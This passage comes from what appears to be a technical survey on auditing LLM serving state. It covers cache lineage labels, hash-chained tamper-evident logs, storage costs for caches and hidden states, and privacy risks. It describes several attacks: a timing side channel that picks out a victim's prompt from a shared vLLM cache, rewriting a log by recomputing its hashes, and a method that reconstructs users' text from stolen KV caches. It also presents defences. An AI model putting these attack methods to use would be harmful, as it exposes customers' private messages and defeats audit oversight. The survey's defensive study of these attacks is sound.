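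None of the three vLLM connectors that Song and colleagues examined passed the salt to the shared store. By timing responses, an attacker on another server could pick out a victim's prompt from 100 candidates with 93% accuracy. An operator who relies on a salt to keep customers apart therefore has to check the shared store as well as vLLM itself.

The five items don't include the text that preceded a passage. In a prefix cache they don't need to, because the tokens $x$ already contain it. In a position-independent cache, adding the earlier text to the lookup key would restrict each entry to requests with the same earlier text, which is prefix reuse again and would eliminate the savings. Lineage for these caches should therefore be stored beside the entry, where it doesn't affect matching. The shop could still use it as a filter and share an entry between customers only if its label contains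 nothing but the shop's own documents, but none of these designs does this.

| Design | What it records | Tested | What carries the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues (FIDES) | Trust and secrecy labels | On AgentDojo | Messages, tool results, variables |
| Cai and colleagues (NeuroTaint) | Links from sources through memory to actions | On 400 scenarios and two older benchmarks | Text, including stored memories |
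| Sarker and colleagues (AAFLOW+) | How the system produced a cache | Speed, memory use and consistency of output, partly with a cost model | Caches |
| Song and colleagues | Model configuration and salt | In vLLM and SGLang | Caches |

Of the four designs, two cover caches but don't record the inputs that shaped them, and the other two track inputs only for text. None of them labels the learned vectors that soft compression produces.

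"Provenance" has other meanings in this field. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 95 publications on where a model's training data came from. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conceptual framework that finds undeclared AI systems in a company by reading traces and configuration data. The framework deliberately collects no prompt content, so it could show that the shop has a help-desk assistant but not why the assistant said no.

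### Making the record hard to alter

An auditor can rely on a lineage record only if nobody has changed it since. Hash chaining makes changes detectable. It relies on a secure hash, such as the 32-byte SHA-256, which in practice changes if the data changes at all. For each new log entry $e_i$, the program hashes the entry together with the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ joins the two pieces of data and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. To check the log, a verifier repeats the calculation from the beginning and reports the first mismatch. The proof of concept in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) works this way. If someone removed $p$ from Monday's lineage entry, that entry's hash would no longer match, and correcting it would break the next one.

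Someone with full control of the log can get around this by recalculating every hash from the change onward. They can also delete entries from the end, because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. The solution is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the log's owner can't change them. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, includes provenance labels in the evidence that it hashes, and periodically signs the latest hash or lodges it with a separate service. If the shop lodged a hash every hour, someone could still rewrite up to the last hour of entries without immediate detection.

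*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the same organisation runs both the assistant and the log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole agent session with a digital signature and a trusted timestamp. The cryptography is well established, but applying it to a complete run is new. Such a seal protects only what the record contains, so it can't supply the cache's lineage if the record omits it.

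A matching hash, like a matching checksum for a cache block, proves that a state is unchanged, but not that it was clean. The policy's cache would have the same hash on Monday and Tuesday, because the paragraph had already influenced the numbers when the shop first hashed them. The auditor also can't recompute the cache and compare hashes unless the computation is exactly repeatable, since any rounding difference would change the hash and look like tampering. Activation fingerprints tolerate such differences. An ordinary hash works well for text, which has no rounding.

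### What an operator can afford to keep

The most direct way to preserve a cache as evidence is to save all of it, but caches are large. An 8-billion-parameter model might have 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number. Counting both keys and values, one token takes up

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes},$$

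or 128 KiB. A prompt of 8,192 tokens takes exactly 1 GiB. At about four bytes per token, its text takes 32 KiB, so the cache is 32,768 times as large.

Hidden states take less storage if the operator keeps only those at the last token, which many monitors use. At 4,096 numbers per layer, they take $32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144$ bytes, or 256 KiB, the same as the cache for two tokens.

The table extends this to a million requests of 8,192 tokens each. The lineage row assumes 50 identifiers of 16 bytes per request.

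| Item | Per request | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash of a state | 32 bytes | 31 MiB |
| Lineage label | 800 bytes | 0.75 GiB |
| Full text of the prompt | 32 KiB | 31 GiB |
| Last token's hidden states, all layers | 256 KiB | 244 GiB |
| Complete key-value cache | 1 GiB | 977 TiB |

An operator can easily keep the hash, the label and the text for every request. Last-token hidden states for a million requests fit on one ordinary disk, so the shop could keep them all for as long as customers usually take to complain. It could realistically save complete caches only for a sample of requests. Saving one in a thousand would take about 1 TiB, but the sample would include the request behind a given complaint only one time in a thousand. The shop would do better to save a cache when a monitor raises an alert.

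Shared caches are an exception, because the system stores each entry once and reuses it for many requests. A 500-token policy takes 62.5 MiB. Ten thousand such passages take about 610 GiB, and keeping a daily version of each for a month would take about 18 TiB. That is expensive for a shop but feasible for a large operator, and it would preserve the contaminated numbers themselves.

Most operators wouldn't need to save the caches themselves. A cache depends only on its text, the text that preceded it, the model and the settings, so an operator can recompute it, apart from rounding, from the logged text and an ordered lineage record. This works only if the lineage is complete. If it omits an earlier cache that the system reused, the recomputed version could be clean when the original was not. Operators could keep a small sample of real caches and compare them with recomputed versions to test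 whether the lineage is good enough to reproduce them.

### Text recovered from stored numbers

Researchers have recovered text from several kinds of intermediate state, so stored numbers that nobody can read directly may still expose customers' messages. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) cites Vec2Text, which recovered text from sentence embeddings, and a later method that recovered text more accurately from deep hidden states. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes another 2025 attack on internal states that many people had assumed were irreversible.

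Luo and colleagues studied key-value caches in a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference. Their main attack needs a copy of the model and a stolen cache from at least one layer. For each position, the attacker runs likely tokens through the copy and chooses the one whose keys and values best match the stolen ones, then moves to the next position.

The test used 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The results below are ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap in wording from 0 to 1. The stronger version assumes the attacker has also seen the caches for some known inputs.

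| Attacker's copy of the model | Basic attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights as the target (five models) | 0.36–0.84 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Base model of a fine-tuned target | 0.23–0.63 | 0.12–0.87 |
| A different model (LLaMA 7B against Llama 2 7B) | 0.00–0.01 | 0.02–0.05 |

The ranges cover the first, middle and last layers. If the shop runs a model with public weights, a thief who takes its cache archive can download the matching model. Keeping the weights secret helps, but fine-tuning a public model protects only partly. The thief could also load the complete cache into the model and tell it to repeat the earlier text. This gave less exact copies (average score 0.42) but often revealed the user's topic.

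An auditor can't use the same attack to recover Monday's paragraph from the policy's cache entry, because the attack recovers tokens whose own keys and values are in the cache, and this entry contains only those of the policy's tokens.

Luo and colleagues report that services almost always leave caches unencrypted because encrypting many gigabytes would slow down every answer. They propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles the numbers with secret matrices in a way that the model can undo. It reduced the recovered text to noise, mostly with less than 1% added delay. Nobody is waiting for an answer while the system writes to an audit archive, so the shop can use ordinary encryption for archived caches, embeddings and hidden states. It should also give them the same access limits and deletion dates as the messages they came from.

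Hashes and labels can also expose private information. Anyone can recover a hashed order number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match, so short texts need a hash that depends on a secret key. A label can reveal that two customers' requests were connected, which is a reason to use random identifiers instead of names.

Customers may also ask the shop to delete their messages, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can alter. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, chains hashes of the content instead of the encrypted content, so the operator can erase the content and the chain still verifies. In the shop, the label would still show that $p$ contributed to Tuesday's answer, but the auditor could no longer read the paragraph or replay its effect. Lineage also makes the deletion more thorough, because the shop can search for every cache, summary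 and memory with $p$ in its label and remove or recompute it.
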